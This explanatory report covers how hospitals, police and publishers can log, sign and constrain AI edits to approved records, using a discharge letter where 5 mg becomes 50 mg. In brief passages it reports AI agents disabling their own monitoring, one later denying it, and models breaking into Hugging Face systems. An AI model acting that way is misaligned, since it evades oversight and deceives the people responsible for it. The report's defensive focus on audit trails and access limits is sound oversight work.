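That entry fits at least three explanations. Dr. A may have typed the extra zero. Dr. A may have asked the tool for simpler wording and not read the result. Or the hospital's software may have started the tool automatically after the signature, when Dr. A was already with another patient. Anyone investigating an overdose would suspect Dr. A first, and Dr. A would have no record to offer in defense.

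A useful entry would rule out two of the three:

| What the entry records | Example | What the hospital can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new text | "5 mg" became "50 mg" | Whether the change is dangerous |
| Time | 2:05 p.m., three minutes after the signature | Whether the doctor could have approved it |
| Tool and model version | Plain-language tool 2.3, model of November 1 | Which other letters may have the same error |
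| Instruction | "Rewrite this letter in simpler words" | Whether the tool did more than someone asked |
| Person on whose authority it ran | Dr. A, through an automatic discharge step | Whom to ask, and who set the tool up |
| Approval relied on | Ward rule 12, which allows changes of wording but not of doses | Whether the change was authorized |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. Dr. A's authority to run the tool doesn't mean Dr. A approved a new dose. Here the entry would show that the tool relied on a rule that forbade the change it made.

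The record system should use a diff to identify changes to the text instead of relying on the tool's description. The hospital also has to keep the tool's output, because running the same model again with the same instruction could produce a different letter. The tool needs its own account so that the log can record both the tool and the person it was working for.

Full entries contain pieces of patients' records, so the log needs the same protection as the records. They also don't always show why someone made a change. In the Irvine study of AI-drafted notes, researchers had the text before and after editing but still couldn't tell why a clinician had deleted a sentence.

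### How a hash-chained log works

Someone who can edit the log file can replace the tool's name with Dr. A's. A hash-chained log makes such tampering detectable because each entry includes the hash of the one before it.

The logging program writes the first entry and computes its hash. It copies that hash into the second entry, then computes a hash of the whole second entry, including the copied value. It does the same for the third, and so on:

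hash of entry n = H(text of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

H is the hash function. With invented four-character hashes (real ones are much longer), the log for the letter might look like this:

| Entry | Event | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dr. A signs the letter | none | 7c2e |
| 2 | AI tool changes "5 mg" to "50 mg" | 7c2e | 91ab |
| 3 | Software sends the letter to the patient | 91ab | e05d |

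If someone rewrites entry 2 to read "AI tool changes font", its hash becomes, say, 3f68, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, 91ab. A program that recalculates the chain finds the mismatch.

A careful tamperer would also update entry 3, which changes its hash, and then update every entry after it. A computer can do this in moments, and the rebuilt chain is consistent. Deleting the last few entries leaves a consistent chain too. The hospital therefore has to give the latest hash to someone the tamperer can't influence. If an outside organization holds e05d, the hospital can detect a rebuilt log because it will end in a different hash. If the hospital sends out a new hash every hour, a tamperer has at most an hour before the next one goes out.

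When the log matches the outside copy, its entries up to that point are the original ones, in the original order, with none missing. But the chain can't show that an entry was true when the program wrote it. If the system records "Document updated by Dr. A" for an edit an AI tool made, the chain preserves that misleading line. The chain also can't reveal an edit the system never logged.

### Keeping the tool away from its own log

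An AI tool that can write to its own log can damage the evidence of its mistakes, even without bad intent. A tool asked to tidy up old files might delete a log along with them, and a tool that writes its own entries can leave out a change it didn't notice making. It is safer to have separate software write the entries and to deny the tool's account permission to change them, delete them or turn logging off. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them later denied it.

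### Police reports drafted by AI

The best-documented dispute over what a log of AI writing should keep involves police departments. Axon, which makes Tasers and many police body cameras, sells a product called Draft One. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a draft report. The officer fills in missing details, corrects errors, and types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the text. Because the AI writes the draft before the officer signs, these cases concern who wrote what, not whether an approved record was changed. But a court that wants to know who added a sentence needs much the same evidence either way.

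The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital-rights group, studied Draft One through public records and Axon's manuals. It found that many officers copied the finished text into a separate records system, and that the AI's draft disappeared when they closed the window. Nobody could then tell whether the officer or the AI had written "the subject made a threatening gesture". An Axon product manager had told an audience that the drafts disappeared by design, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

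In Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, an Axon spokesperson replied that officers remain fully responsible for their reports and that Draft One follows the long-standing practice of saving only the final, approved version. EFF had already answered a similar argument. It said that an officer revising a report in a word processor is changing their own words, whereas a Draft One report is written by both the AI and the officer, and the discarded draft is the only record of what the AI wrote.

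EFF's argument is stronger on this point. Some AI errors are obvious without a log. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) describes a Utah report that said an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. But if the film had been a thriller and the draft had said that a man mentioned a gun, a defense lawyer would want to know whether the officer remembered hearing that or had merely failed to delete it.

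Comparing the two versions was also technically possible. Axon's *FAQ* (2025) describes a program in which a language model compared drafts with the submitted reports so that Axon could improve its product. Police agencies could opt out. The program kept only summaries of the edits, with personal details removed, such as "Addition of evidence and chain of custody to document weapon". These summaries might help an engineer, but a court would need the actual wording of the edits.

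### What California's law requires

California's governor signed Senate Bill 524 on October 10, 2025, according to the public radio station KVPR (2025). The resulting law, *Penal Code section 13663*, has three main requirements. A police report written wholly or partly with AI must disclose that and name every program used. The officer must sign the report and verify that its facts are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft and an audit trail for as long as it keeps the official report.

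The law also provides that a draft is not an officer's statement. Without this rule, an officer who corrected the AI's "red car" to "blue car" might appear in court to have changed their story.

The audit trail has to identify only the person who used the AI and any footage the AI used. An earlier version of the bill would also have required it to name whoever changed the report, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The Assembly narrowed the requirement, according to a later analysis by the California Legislature (2025). The bill's sponsor, the California Public Defenders Association, still welcomed the result. In a California Senate press release, the association's director, Kate Chatfield, said that "too often, police narratives become the default truth" even when they contain errors.

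EFF had warned that Draft One could not comply with the bill as the product then worked. Axon responded with a feature that keeps the original drafts. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes what the product now records, which can be compared with the law:

| Item | Draft One | California's law |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new text | The first AI draft, if the department turns retention on, but no edited versions before the final report | First draft and official report |
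| Tool and model | The tool, with no model version among the listed details | Name of each AI program |
| Instruction and input | Footage used, type of incident, charges, and whether the officer typed or narrated extra details | Footage used |
| Person | The officer who requested the draft | The person who used the AI |
| Approval | The statement the officer signed | The officer's signature |

Having both the first draft and the official report is an improvement, because a diff shows everything that changed between them. However, Draft One doesn't store what an officer types or speaks before it generates a draft. If the draft includes a driver smelling of alcohol and nobody mentions alcohol on the recording, the officer may have typed that detail in, or the model may have invented it. The log shows only that the officer added something.

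The record of approval also has gaps. An officer who copies the draft in small pieces can take up to half of it before the software requires a signature. An officer can also sign, paste the text into another company's records system, and keep editing it there, where Draft One doesn't log the changes.

The law's definition of AI is also narrow. It covers systems that draft reports from footage or from an officer's dictation, but would probably exclude an ordinary AI proofreader that altered a report after the officer had signed it, even though that case is more dangerous.

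### The law's first year

The law took effect in January 2026, and its clearest result so far is the change to Axon's product. But the new feature is off by default, so a California department has to turn it on. A second setting deletes drafts when the department deletes the related footage. Axon advises departments not to use this setting if they must keep reports longer than footage, since they would lose drafts that the law requires them to keep.

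The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's policy, *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, repeats the law's rules on disclosure, signatures and first drafts. San Diego's police department went further and banned AI-written reports earlier in 2026, but on July 31 it asked companies for information about software that could help officers write them. The estimated value of a contract is $500,000 to $3 million, according to McWhinney (2026) in *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports*.

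No public audit seems to show how many departments keep the drafts, and there is no well-known case in which a retained draft changed the outcome. Prosecutors who don't want to depend on such records can refuse the reports. According to EFF, the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, has done so.

### The Horizon scandal

The British Post Office's experience with Horizon, which predates AI tools, is a warning about trusting a computer's records. The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Horizon sometimes showed a shortfall in a branch's accounts, and the Post Office held the subpostmasters who ran the branches responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 of them of theft, false accounting and similar offenses in cases that relied on Horizon data. Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions by law in 2024.

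For years, the Post Office denied that anyone could alter a branch's accounts remotely. In December 2019, in *Bates v Post Office*, the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, change or delete transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Some inserted transactions could look as if the subpostmaster had entered them, which is the same problem as in "Document updated by Dr. A". Courts had sent some subpostmasters to prison on the evidence of these accounts.

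The law made it harder to challenge the records. Until 1999, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that Parliament repealed that rule, and that courts have since presumed under the common law that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Expert Witness Institute (EWI, 2025) notes that a defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty. The side relying on the evidence must then prove that the software was working.

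In practice, a subpostmaster needed Horizon's technical records to show a fault, and the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled those records. In its press release on possible reform, the UK government blamed the miscarriages of justice on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. That fairly describes what the Post Office did, but the presumption made those failures more damaging, because a defendant without access to the logs could hardly produce evidence against them.

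The presumption that software was working suits language models poorly. A cash register that adds up a bill wrongly is malfunctioning, but a model that turns 5 mg into 50 mg is still doing what its makers designed it to do, which is generate likely text. A court could therefore correctly presume that the model was working even when the dose in evidence is wrong.

Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice took evidence on the presumption from January to April 2025. It favored limiting any change to evidence that software generates, including AI, and leaving out evidence that a device merely records. An email reworded by an AI tool could be hard to put in either category. Probable Futures, an academic research project, argued that both the old rule and the presumption are out of date for systems that produce uncertain results. In September 2026, the government's page for the call for evidence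 still showed no outcome, so the presumption appears to remain in force.

### Who reads the log?

A log reveals a change only if a person or program reads it. No published figure seems to exist for how often hospitals, publishers or law firms review their logs of AI edits. The available evidence comes from a few cases and isn't encouraging.

Police departments using Draft One, Axon's AI tool for drafting police reports, often had no practical way to start a review of those reports in 2025. EFF found that a full review could mean opening the logs of hundreds or thousands of officers one at a time. When a Colorado department needed a list of its AI-drafted reports, an Axon representative replied that "this wasn't a scenario we anticipated needing to make easy," although Axon had such a list for its own use.

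Labeling reports made AI use much easier to trace. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a disclosure in each report, which let it search for the words "Draft One" and find more than 3,000 reports from about four months. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, had turned off the default disclosure, according to Kiowa County Press, and told EFF they couldn't produce a list. Axon has since added a report that shows use across a whole department, which answers part of EFF's criticism, but a supervisor still can't tell from a list which reports have errors.

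Reading every entry is rarely realistic. Suppose a hospital sends 400 letters a day and an AI tool makes 20 edits in each. The log gains 8,000 entries a day, which would take about 11 hours to read at five seconds each. A program that listed only the changes to protected content might reduce these to 80, which a pharmacist could read in about seven minutes.

Even an automatic alert only helps if someone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its models on June 27, 2026. OpenAI failed to act on this and other signs before the models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. This single case from computer security doesn't show how often people ignore alerts. But OpenAI had the software, the staff and several weeks' warning. The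 hospital in the example has much less time, because the patient may take the first 50 mg tablet that evening.

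## Can a hash or digital signature expose an unapproved change?

A pharmacist who receives the discharge letter can't read the hospital's audit trail, which wouldn't show an edit the software never logged anyway. A digital signature lets the pharmacist check the letter itself for changes. Signing reduces the file to a single number and then protects that number.

### From a checksum to a hash

A computer stores each character as a number. In the standard code, "5" is 53, "0" is 48, a space is 32, "m" is 109 and "g" is 103. To make a simple checksum, add the codes and take the remainder after dividing by 97:

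| Text | Sum of the codes | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mg | 53 + 32 + 109 + 103 = 297 | 6 |
| 50 mg | 53 + 48 + 32 + 109 + 103 = 345 | 54 |
| 05 mg | 48 + 53 + 32 + 109 + 103 = 345 | 54 |

A pharmacist who knows that the signed dose has a checksum of 6 can tell that "50 mg" is wrong. But "05 mg" has the same checksum as "50 mg", because the order of the characters doesn't affect the sum. A matching checksum is also easy to forge, since typing 47 spaces after "50 mg" brings the checksum back to 6.

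Cryptographers design hash functions to avoid both problems. SHA-256, a common one, turns a file of any length into a number of up to 78 digits, and changing one character gives a completely different number. Some files must share a hash, since there are more possible files than hashes, but finding two that do should take more computing power than anyone has.

Hash functions can become unsafe with age. In 2017, researchers from Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, produced two PDF files that looked different but had the same hash under SHA-1, an older function. This took about nine quintillion hash computations.

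### Signing and verifying

Anyone who can replace the letter can also replace a hash sent with it. The doctor's software therefore signs the hash with a private key, which is a secret number, and everyone else checks the signature with a matching public key.

RSA, a signature method from the 1970s, can be shown in miniature with the checksum above. Suppose the public key is the pair of numbers 3 and 115, and the private key is 59. With "mod 115" meaning the remainder after dividing by 115:

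signing: 6^59 mod 115 = 31

verifying: 31^3 mod 115 = 6

The doctor's software sends the letter with the signature 31. The pharmacist's software cubes 31, takes the remainder and gets 6. It then computes the checksum of the letter it received. If the letter says "5 mg", the checksum is also 6, so the signature is valid, but if it says "50 mg", the checksum is 54 and verification fails.

The method is secure only if outsiders can't work out the private key. In this example they can, because 115 is 5 × 23 and calculating the key from those factors is easy. Real RSA keys use numbers of about 600 digits or more, which no publicly known method can factor on today's computers.

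The pharmacist also has to know that the public key belongs to the doctor. A certificate authority checks the doctor's identity and issues a certificate that links the doctor's name to the key. If someone steals the private key, the authority can revoke the certificate.

### Adding a trusted time

A signature can include a date, but the date comes from the clock on the signer's own computer, which someone can set back. A thief with a stolen key could sign a false letter and date it to the week before the theft.

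A time-stamping authority can prove that a signed letter existed by a certain time. The hospital sends the authority a hash of the signed letter, not the letter itself. The authority adds the current time, signs the hash and time together, and returns the result. If the stamp reads 2:03 p.m., the signed letter already existed at 2:03, so it can't contain a change that a tool made at 2:05.

### A valid signature on a wrong record

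A valid signature shows that the file hasn't changed since someone used the private key to sign it. It doesn't show that Dr. A read the letter or that the dose was right. If the plain-language tool changes 5 mg to 50 mg before the letter is signed, the signature will still be valid. Cryptography would not have helped in *Noland* either, because the 21 false quotations would already have been in the brief when the lawyer signed it.

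Scanners have caused the same problem without AI. In 2013, David Kriesel, a German computer scientist, found that some Xerox copiers changed numbers in the documents they scanned. On one building plan, the listed area of a room changed from 21.11 to 14.13 square meters. To save space, the copiers matched patches of the page that looked alike, stored one and reused it for the others, so a sharp but incorrect digit could replace the original. Xerox at first linked the fault to a low-quality setting, then confirmed that it could occur at other settings and released a fix.

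Suppose an office had scanned that plan, signed the scan and shredded the paper. The signature would expose any later change to the scan, but it would still verify every time with the wrong area in the file.

### Why harmless conversions break the signature

A signature covers the exact file, so verification also fails after a harmless change. If the hospital converts the signed letter from Word to PDF, the signature no longer matches, even if every word is the same. A journal can't carry an author's signature through production because production begins by converting the manuscript.

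This makes a failed check hard to interpret. If a hospital converts 400 letters a day after signing and two of them have a dangerous change, all 400 fail. Staff would soon learn to ignore the warning. There are three main remedies, which treat the two kinds of change differently:

| What the hospital signs | After a change of font | After "5 mg" becomes "50 mg" |
|---|---|---|
| The finished file, as the last step | Fails | Fails |
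| The content, without the layout | Still valid | Fails |
| Each transformation, as it happens | Still valid, with the change listed | Still valid if the tool signed its own edit |

**Signing last** is the simplest approach. The hospital finishes all rewording and formatting, then the doctor reads and signs the final file. This suits a letter that leaves the hospital once, but not a paper that a publisher will release as both a PDF and a web page. It is useless if software applies the signature automatically and nobody reads the final version.

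To sign content, the hospital stores the letter as labeled fields, such as drug, dose and frequency. Before hashing, the software puts the fields in a fixed order with fixed spacing, so that two systems with the same data always compute the same hash. Any program can then display the letter in its own font without affecting the signature. US rules on electronic prescriptions for controlled drugs similarly let software convert the structure of the fields on the way to the pharmacy, but a change to the required content, even a shortened entry, makes the prescription invalid. Signing fields works well for a dose but less well for a paragraph of medical reasoning, which has to go into one large field where changing a comma invalidates the signature. The doctor also has to trust the program that displays the fields, because the signature covers the data and not what appears on the screen.

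The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe and Microsoft, has a standard for signing each change to a file. The standard is best known for labeling photographs and AI-generated images, but it also covers PDFs. When a program edits a file, it attaches a signed record, called a manifest, that identifies the earlier version, lists the type of edit and contains a hash of the new version. Each new manifest points to the previous one, so a reader can trace the file back to the original.

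For a signed letter, such a chain would show that an AI tool had reworded it and when. But as the last row of the table shows, a tool that changes 5 mg to 50 mg can sign a valid manifest for its edit, and the reader must still compare the two letters to find the extra zero. Programs that don't support the standard may also drop the manifests. A signed claim can also be false. In 2025, a photographer got a Nikon camera to attach valid credentials to an image the camera had not originally captured as claimed. Nikon suspended the credential service and revoked the certificates.

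### Misleading changes to signed PDFs

Readers rarely verify a signature themselves. They rely on a PDF viewer to display a message such as "Signed and all signatures are valid", and some viewers have displayed it when they shouldn't have.

In 2019, Vladislav Mladenov, Christian Mainka and colleagues reported in *1 Trillion Dollar Refund* that they could fool 21 of 22 desktop PDF viewers, including Adobe's. They produced a document that promised them a trillion-dollar refund and appeared to carry a valid signature from Amazon. In 2021, members of the group showed that 16 of 29 viewers accepted files in which someone had hidden content before the file was signed and revealed it afterwards.

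None of this broke the underlying cryptography. The PDF format allows additions to a signed file so a second person can sign it or fill in a form. The PDF viewer has to determine whether an addition is harmless and whether the signature covers the text on the screen, and many viewers did so incorrectly. The researchers warned the makers before publishing, and Adobe and others released fixes, but these don't protect people who use old viewers.

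An AI tool that rewrote a letter by accident would be unlikely to reproduce these deliberate tricks. An ordinary edit would usually make the signature fail verification or trigger a notice that the file has changed since signing. A reader who sees such a notice should open the signed version, which many viewers can recover, and compare it with the current one.

### EU law and everyday practice

The EU's 2014 eIDAS regulation on electronic identification defines several levels of electronic signature. An "advanced" signature must identify the signer and be linked to the signed data so that "any subsequent change in the data is detectable". A "qualified" signature also needs a certified device and a certificate from a supervised provider, and has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. Organizations can use electronic seals, which work the same way but name a hospital or publisher, for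 example, instead of a person.

US law is looser. Under a federal statute from 2000, an electronic signature can be a sound, symbol or process that someone adopts with the intent to sign, so a typed name can be enough. FDA's stricter rule, Part 11, requires a secure link between signature and record but does not always require cryptography.

Signing practice varies by country and profession. In US federal courts, a lawyer's signature is usually a typed name on a document filed through the lawyer's account, although courts accept hashes to authenticate copied digital evidence. German lawyers must file electronically, using either a qualified signature or a secure mailbox tied to their identity. In US hospitals, signing a note typically means clicking a button in the record system, but electronic prescriptions for controlled drugs need a digital signature. German doctors sign electronic prescriptions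 with a qualified signature from a professional smart card.

Journals seem to use signatures least. No large publisher appears to give readers a routine way to check an article against a signed version of record. Comparing hashes of downloaded PDFs may not work. In 2022, the neuroscientist Jonny Saunders noticed that Elsevier put a different identifier into each downloaded copy of an article, so two copies with identical text had different hashes.

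A publisher's signature would also do little to expose the stealth corrections that Aquarius and colleagues documented, because the publisher holds the key and could replace a figure and sign the new file. To expose the change, a reader would need the old file, its hash or a time stamp from someone outside the publisher.

### The December 2026 announcements

Every digital signature depends on a mathematical problem that outsiders can't solve. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in cryptography that the internet relies on for security while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they were there from the start. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They have not named the algorithms, so the public can't tell whether the weaknesses affect signatures,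 encryption or both.

On December 2, the NSA, which protects classified US networks, confirmed in a joint statement with two other agencies that AI companies had already told the US government about discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to new algorithms.

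Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery through classified channels and confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the center's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, said he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The center kept its existing deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. Claessens (2026) writes in *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* that the European Commission said it shared the American concern and that German authorities did not rule out shortening their own deadlines.

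The new algorithms, called post-quantum, are meant to withstand quantum computers, which could break many current methods if anyone builds a large enough one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its first three standards for them in 2024 after a long public process, as SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) recounts. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses do not affect these standards, and both plan to finish switching their systems in the first half of 2027. On December 3, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in the standards after assessing other research that Anthropic had published, and urged organizations to switch faster.

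### Post-quantum signatures

Two of the three 2024 standards are for signatures. ML-DSA depends on a problem about grids of points in many dimensions, and SLH-DSA depends only on hash functions. SLH-DSA builds on a simple scheme from the 1970s. In that scheme, the signer makes two secret numbers for each binary digit of the document's hash and publishes a hash of each one. To sign, the signer reveals one number from each pair, depending on whether the digit is 0 or 1. Anyone can check the revealed numbers against the published hashes, but a forger with a different document would need secrets the signer never revealed. Each set of secrets can be used for only one signature, so SLH-DSA combines many sets.

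ML-DSA signatures take 2,420 to 4,627 bytes and SLH-DSA signatures take 7,856 to 49,856, compared with 256 for a common RSA signature. The extra length hardly matters for a discharge letter, which is often larger than any of these signatures.

A bigger worry is that post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new, as security expert Bruce Schneier points out in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that was not in production use. Against a reduced version of HAWK, the attack takes a few hours and lets anyone who runs the code recover keys and sign messages of their choice, according to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). A similar attack on a scheme in real use could let someone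 put a doctor's valid signature on any letter.

One precaution is to sign each record twice, with an old method and a new one, and accept it only if both signatures are valid. A forger would then have to break both methods. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, recommends combining old and new algorithms in this way during the transition, which it expects to last until 2035 (*Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*, 2026).

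A June 2026 US executive order reportedly sets post-quantum deadlines of 2030 for encryption key exchange and 2031 for signatures, though the source for those dates, Heffernan's *Post-Quantum Has a Deadline* (2026), is an article on a trading news site. Encryption is more urgent because an adversary can copy encrypted files today and read them once the encryption fails, and the owner can't take the copies back. A signature that is still secure can be renewed before it fails.

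### Keeping a signature valid for decades

Some records have to be kept for longer than the cryptography protecting them stays secure. EU rules, for instance, require the organizers of a clinical trial to keep its main documents for at least 25 years.

An archive can extend the life of a signature by time-stamping it again. Suppose a hospital signs a letter in 2026 with an older method. In 2028, its archive gathers the letter, the signature, the certificates and the first time stamp, computes a new hash over all of them, and obtains a new stamp with a post-quantum signature. By 2050, anyone may be able to forge the 2026 signature. But the 2028 stamp shows that the whole package existed in 2028, so the old signature is still good evidence if nobody could forge it then. The archive repeats the process whenever the newest stamp's cryptography begins to weaken. It has to hash the full files each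 time, in case the old hash function fails.

The new stamp has to come before the old method fails. If someone could already forge such signatures in 2027, the package might contain a forgery, and the 2028 stamp would preserve it. Since the December announcement, it is harder to judge whether a stamp came in time, because Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries and someone else may have found the same weaknesses earlier. If the weaknesses do affect signatures, an archive has no date from which to distrust them. It would be prudent to renew the stamps on the most important records now instead of waiting for an official deadline.

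An archive can renew the time stamps on a million letters with a single new one. It hashes each letter, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until one hash remains, then time-stamps that hash. To prove later that a particular letter was included, the archive needs only about 20 other hashes, since 2^20 is roughly a million.

A hash can also be dated without a signature if enough people have a copy of it. In 1995, the company Surety began printing a weekly hash of its customers' records in the classified notices of *The New York Times*. To pass off a changed record as one from an earlier week, a forger would have to break the hash function or replace that week's newspaper in every library that kept it.

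## Can the tool be limited to changes a person has authorized?

A log or a signature can show that a tool changed a dose, but only after it has done so. A hospital can also set up its software so that the tool can't make the change, or so that a changed letter can't go out.

### Read-only access

The simplest restriction is to let the tool read the signed letter but not write to it. Anything the tool produces then goes into a new file. Google, for example, lists one permission that lets an outside program only view a person's documents, and another that lets it edit and delete every file in their Drive.

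Read-only access protects the original whatever the model does. But if the hospital sends the patient the new file the tool produced, the signed letter in the archive can still list 5 mg while the patient takes 50 mg. Read-only access is enough for a tool that searches or checks records, but not for one whose output replaces them.

If a tool has to write to a document, the software can tie each edit to one version. Google's *REST Resource* describes how a program can name the revision it wants to edit and specify what happens if someone has changed the document since. If a nurse corrects the letter just before the tool's edit arrives, the system can reject the edit instead of applying it to text the doctor hasn't seen.

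### Patches that other software applies

In the system that made all 415 of Davineni's test edits correctly, the model only fills in a short form with the field to change, the new value and the reason. Ordinary software then finds the old value in the file and replaces only those characters. If the software finds no match, or finds several and can't determine which to change, it rejects the edit.

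Refusing ambiguous edits matters in prose because phrases often recur. When the search text in Liu's tests appeared more than once, the software changed the first match. In a letter that lists two drugs at 5 mg, this could change the wrong dose.

Refusing a patch also leaves work undone. Davineni applied the same model-written patches with several programs. A strict program that required correct line numbers accepted 2.7% of them. Another ignored the line numbers but required the surrounding text to match in exactly one place. It made 67.5% of the edits correctly and none incorrectly. The tolerant program accepted 96% but misapplied one patch in seven.

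Finding the right place to edit can be harder for a model than writing the new text. *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* (2026) tested models that fill in blanks across a text instead of writing from left to right. These models could make coordinated changes when the researchers supplied the locations, but were much less able to when they had to choose the locations themselves. A small test on Wiki sentences showed the same pattern. Selecting a passage before asking for an edit therefore helps the tool make the change, in addition to restricting where it can do so.

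A patch format also gives the model an easy way to make no changes. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a model that returns either patches tied to specific lines or an empty answer.

*PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) adds automatic checks for research papers. The model can replace one block of up to 40 lines. The software keeps the edit only if the paper still converts to a PDF without serious errors, every citation is already in the paper's records, and every reported result is in the experiment log.

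In a trial with 192 planted faults, the system accepted 75% of the edits proposed by Qwen3.7-plus, an Alibaba model. It rejected the rest because the model tried to delete lines by submitting empty replacements, which the rules forbid. Adding a sentence to the instructions raised acceptance to 100%, but the share of accepted edits that fully fixed the fault fell from 94% to 85%. No accepted edit contained an invented citation or number, but one replaced a fake citation with a real one that belonged to a different claim, because the software checks whether a source exists in the paper, not whether it supports the sentence.

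PatchWrite has a dangerous fallback. When it rejects an edit, it lets the model rewrite the whole section to finish the job. If the record is signed, the tool should keep the signed text instead.

Patching may also correct language less well. On grammar correction, where a perfect score is 1, Diab's small editing models scored 0.27 to 0.32, while matched models that rewrote the text scored 0.36 to 0.40.

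### Placeholders for protected content

Patches don't suit a plain-language rewrite, which changes nearly every sentence. Instead, software can hide the protected content from the model. The software replaces "5 mg" with a placeholder such as DOSE-A, stores the real value in a private table, and restores it after the rewrite. The model can't miscopy a dose it never receives, but it can still drop, alter or invent a placeholder.

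People also use the technique to keep names and other private details from outside AI services. *PromptGraph* (2026) describes a program that restores a placeholder only if it matches an entry in the table and passes further checks. The program leaves altered or invented placeholders unresolved. In a hospital, an unresolved or missing placeholder should stop the letter from being sent.

*Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026), a benchmark for this technique, set a target of restoring at least 99% of name placeholders. At a 99% success rate, a letter with ten placeholders would have about a 10% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.99^10), assuming failures are independent. A hospital would therefore need to check every letter for missing placeholders, even if its model met the target.

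A letter can still be wrong even if every placeholder comes back intact. If the model swaps DOSE-A and DOSE-B, each drug is listed with the other's dose. Putting each drug and its dose in a single placeholder prevents this, but hiding more of the text limits what the tool can do. For example, it can't explain a medicine in plain language if it can't see the name.

### Comparing the two versions

After an edit, a program can list the numbers, names, negations, quotations and references in both versions and reject the new version if the lists differ. In *CHASE* (2026), an AI auditor examined 3,472 AI rewrites meant to improve documents' rankings and found that 2.3% had lost a citation and 2.1% a quotation, which a simple comparison could catch. Another 3.4% contained invented content, which is harder to detect unless it includes a new name or number.

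The program has to compare items in context, because a letter with two drugs' doses swapped still contains the same drugs and numbers. The program also needs a list of equivalent terms, or it will stop a letter when "once daily" is changed to "once a day".

Changes to ordinary words must be checked for meaning. AI models are unreliable at this, but Kaliutau found that giving the four models a checklist of items such as certainty, frequency, negation and scope reduced wrong approvals by 24 to 76 percentage points. Three of them then approved at most one altered passage each, out of nearly 80, but Google's Gemma 4 31B still approved 19 of 80.

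DeepSeek V4 Flash approved one passage without the checklist, noting a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift", but rejected the same passage when given the checklist.

The experiment included no correct passages that had been fully reworded, so it can't show how many good rewrites the checklist would block. One warning sign is that GLM 5.3 Flash, when using the checklist, rejected eight of 77 passages in which only a heading had changed.

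### Approval that lapses

Software can also cancel an approval when the approved text changes. On GitHub, a site where teams store and review code, a programmer submits proposed changes, called a pull request, for a colleague to approve. Teams can turn on a setting that cancels the approval if anything is added to the request. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns that without this setting, a developer can get one version approved and submit another.

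Developers used to be able to add unreviewed edits while combining an approved change with the main code on their own computers. For projects with these protections, GitHub now rejects the combined code unless it exactly matches the version its own software produces (GitHub, 2023).

An approval can also lapse when the text being edited changes. Suppose a doctor approves the edit "double the dose" when the letter says 5 mg. If someone then corrects the letter to 10 mg, the same edit produces 20 mg instead of the 10 mg the doctor approved.

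This can cancel approvals unnecessarily. Bazarova, writing for the software company Gearset, describes teams that approve several pull requests, merge the first, and find that the others have lost their approvals although their contents haven't changed. Graphite's tool *dismiss-stale-approvals* (2024) cancels an approval only if the proposed changes themselves differ. A hospital could similarly ignore font changes, so that a new letterhead doesn't send 400 letters back to their doctors for approval.

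Letting an approval lapse protects the patient only if the software that sends the letters checks that the approval is still valid. Doctors who have to approve letters repeatedly may also stop reading them.

### The discharge letter, step by step

Suppose the discharge letter has a third sentence: "Call the ward if you feel dizzy or faint." The hospital lets an AI tool simplify the wording but not change doses, drugs or instructions not to do something.

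The signed letter is read-only. Software makes a copy, replaces the dose and the drug name with placeholders, and sends the tool this text:

Take DOSE-A once daily. Do not restart DRUG-A. Call the ward if you feel dizzy or faint.

The word "not" stays visible so that the tool can reword the sentence around it. When the text comes back, a program checks the placeholders, restores the real values, and compares each sentence with the signed letter. These are four possible results:

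| What the tool returns | Placeholders | Comparison with the signed letter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take DOSE-A once a day. Do not start taking DRUG-A again. | All present | Matches, since the hospital's list treats "once a day" as "once daily" | Goes to the doctor |
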